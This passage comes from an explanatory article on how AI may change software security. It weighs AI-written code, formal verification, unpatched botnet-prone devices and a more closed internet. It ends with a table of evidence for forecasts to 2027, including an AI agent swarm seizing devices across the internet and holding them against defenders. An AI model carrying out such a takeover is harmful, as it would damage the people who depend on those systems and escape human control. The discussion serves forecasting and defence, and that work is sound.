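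AI could move a program into any of these rows. If it triples the amount of new code and the code is no safer, 100 new flaws a year become 300. If AI writes all of that code with a tenth as many flaws per line, the 300 become 30. Veracode's finding about the risks in AI-written code is evidence for the worse outcome, but Brockman says OpenAI has started training models specifically to write secure code.

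Although an attacker needs only one flaw, cutting 1,000 to 200 still helps if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones, as they often did in the cases described earlier. The remaining 200 are then mostly flaws the defenders' models missed, and an attacker with a similar model will probably miss them too. A better model could find some of them, so the software's maker has to search again whenever one comes out.

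Brockman also hopes that AI will make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which has usually been too laborious for large programs. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, but it can't correct a bad specification. If Tallybox's specification didn't require that customers see only their own invoices, a verified Tallybox could still show them everyone's. A proof also wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal.

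Devices that nobody updates stay vulnerable no matter what the makers of new software do. Most of the 3 million devices in the March operation were cameras, video recorders and home routers. Attackers can hijack some devices without exploiting a software flaw. Mirai, a botnet from 2016, grew by trying 64 common combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords, according to DoNews. Owners rarely notice, because a hijacked camera still works. WannaCry infection attempts continue nine years after Hutchins stopped its ransomware.

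These devices disappear only when they break or someone replaces them, so until then others have to contain them, for instance by having internet providers block their attacks. This is one reason to expect a more closed internet even if software improves. Azhar (2026), in *The internet’s Wuhan moment*, thinks things will get worse before the internet ends up safer but less open. Krugman compares the result to a gated community, where visitors can enter only if someone has put their names on a list.

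### What would count as evidence by the end of 2027?

Amodei's forecast is hard to refute because it concerns what a swarm could do. If nothing happens by September 2027, he can say that companies became more careful in time. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the year 2000 computer bug, which did little damage partly because people worked hard to fix it. A better test would use results that depend on whether the forecast is right, even if disaster is avoided.

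| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm could take over the internet | In a realistic test, agents seize many kinds of device and keep them while defenders fight back | More capable agents still lose control within hours once defenders respond |
| The open internet becomes unusable | Banks, shops and governments close public websites for months or admit only approved visitors | Closures last a day or two, as most did after the PHP flaws |
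| Crime gets much worse | Orange counts 30,000 or more extortion cases in 2027 | The count stays near 14,000 |
| AI favors defenders | New models find fewer serious flaws in each new version of Firefox or Chrome, and fewer break-ins start with an exploit | New models keep finding as many flaws as before, and attackers exploit more of them |

The 14,000 figure is roughly what the old 36% trend gives for 2027 if 2026 ends at about 10,000. To reach 30,000, the number would have to triple in one year. The last two forecasts in the table could both come true, because Firefox can become very hard to attack while criminals move on to schools, clinics and small firms.
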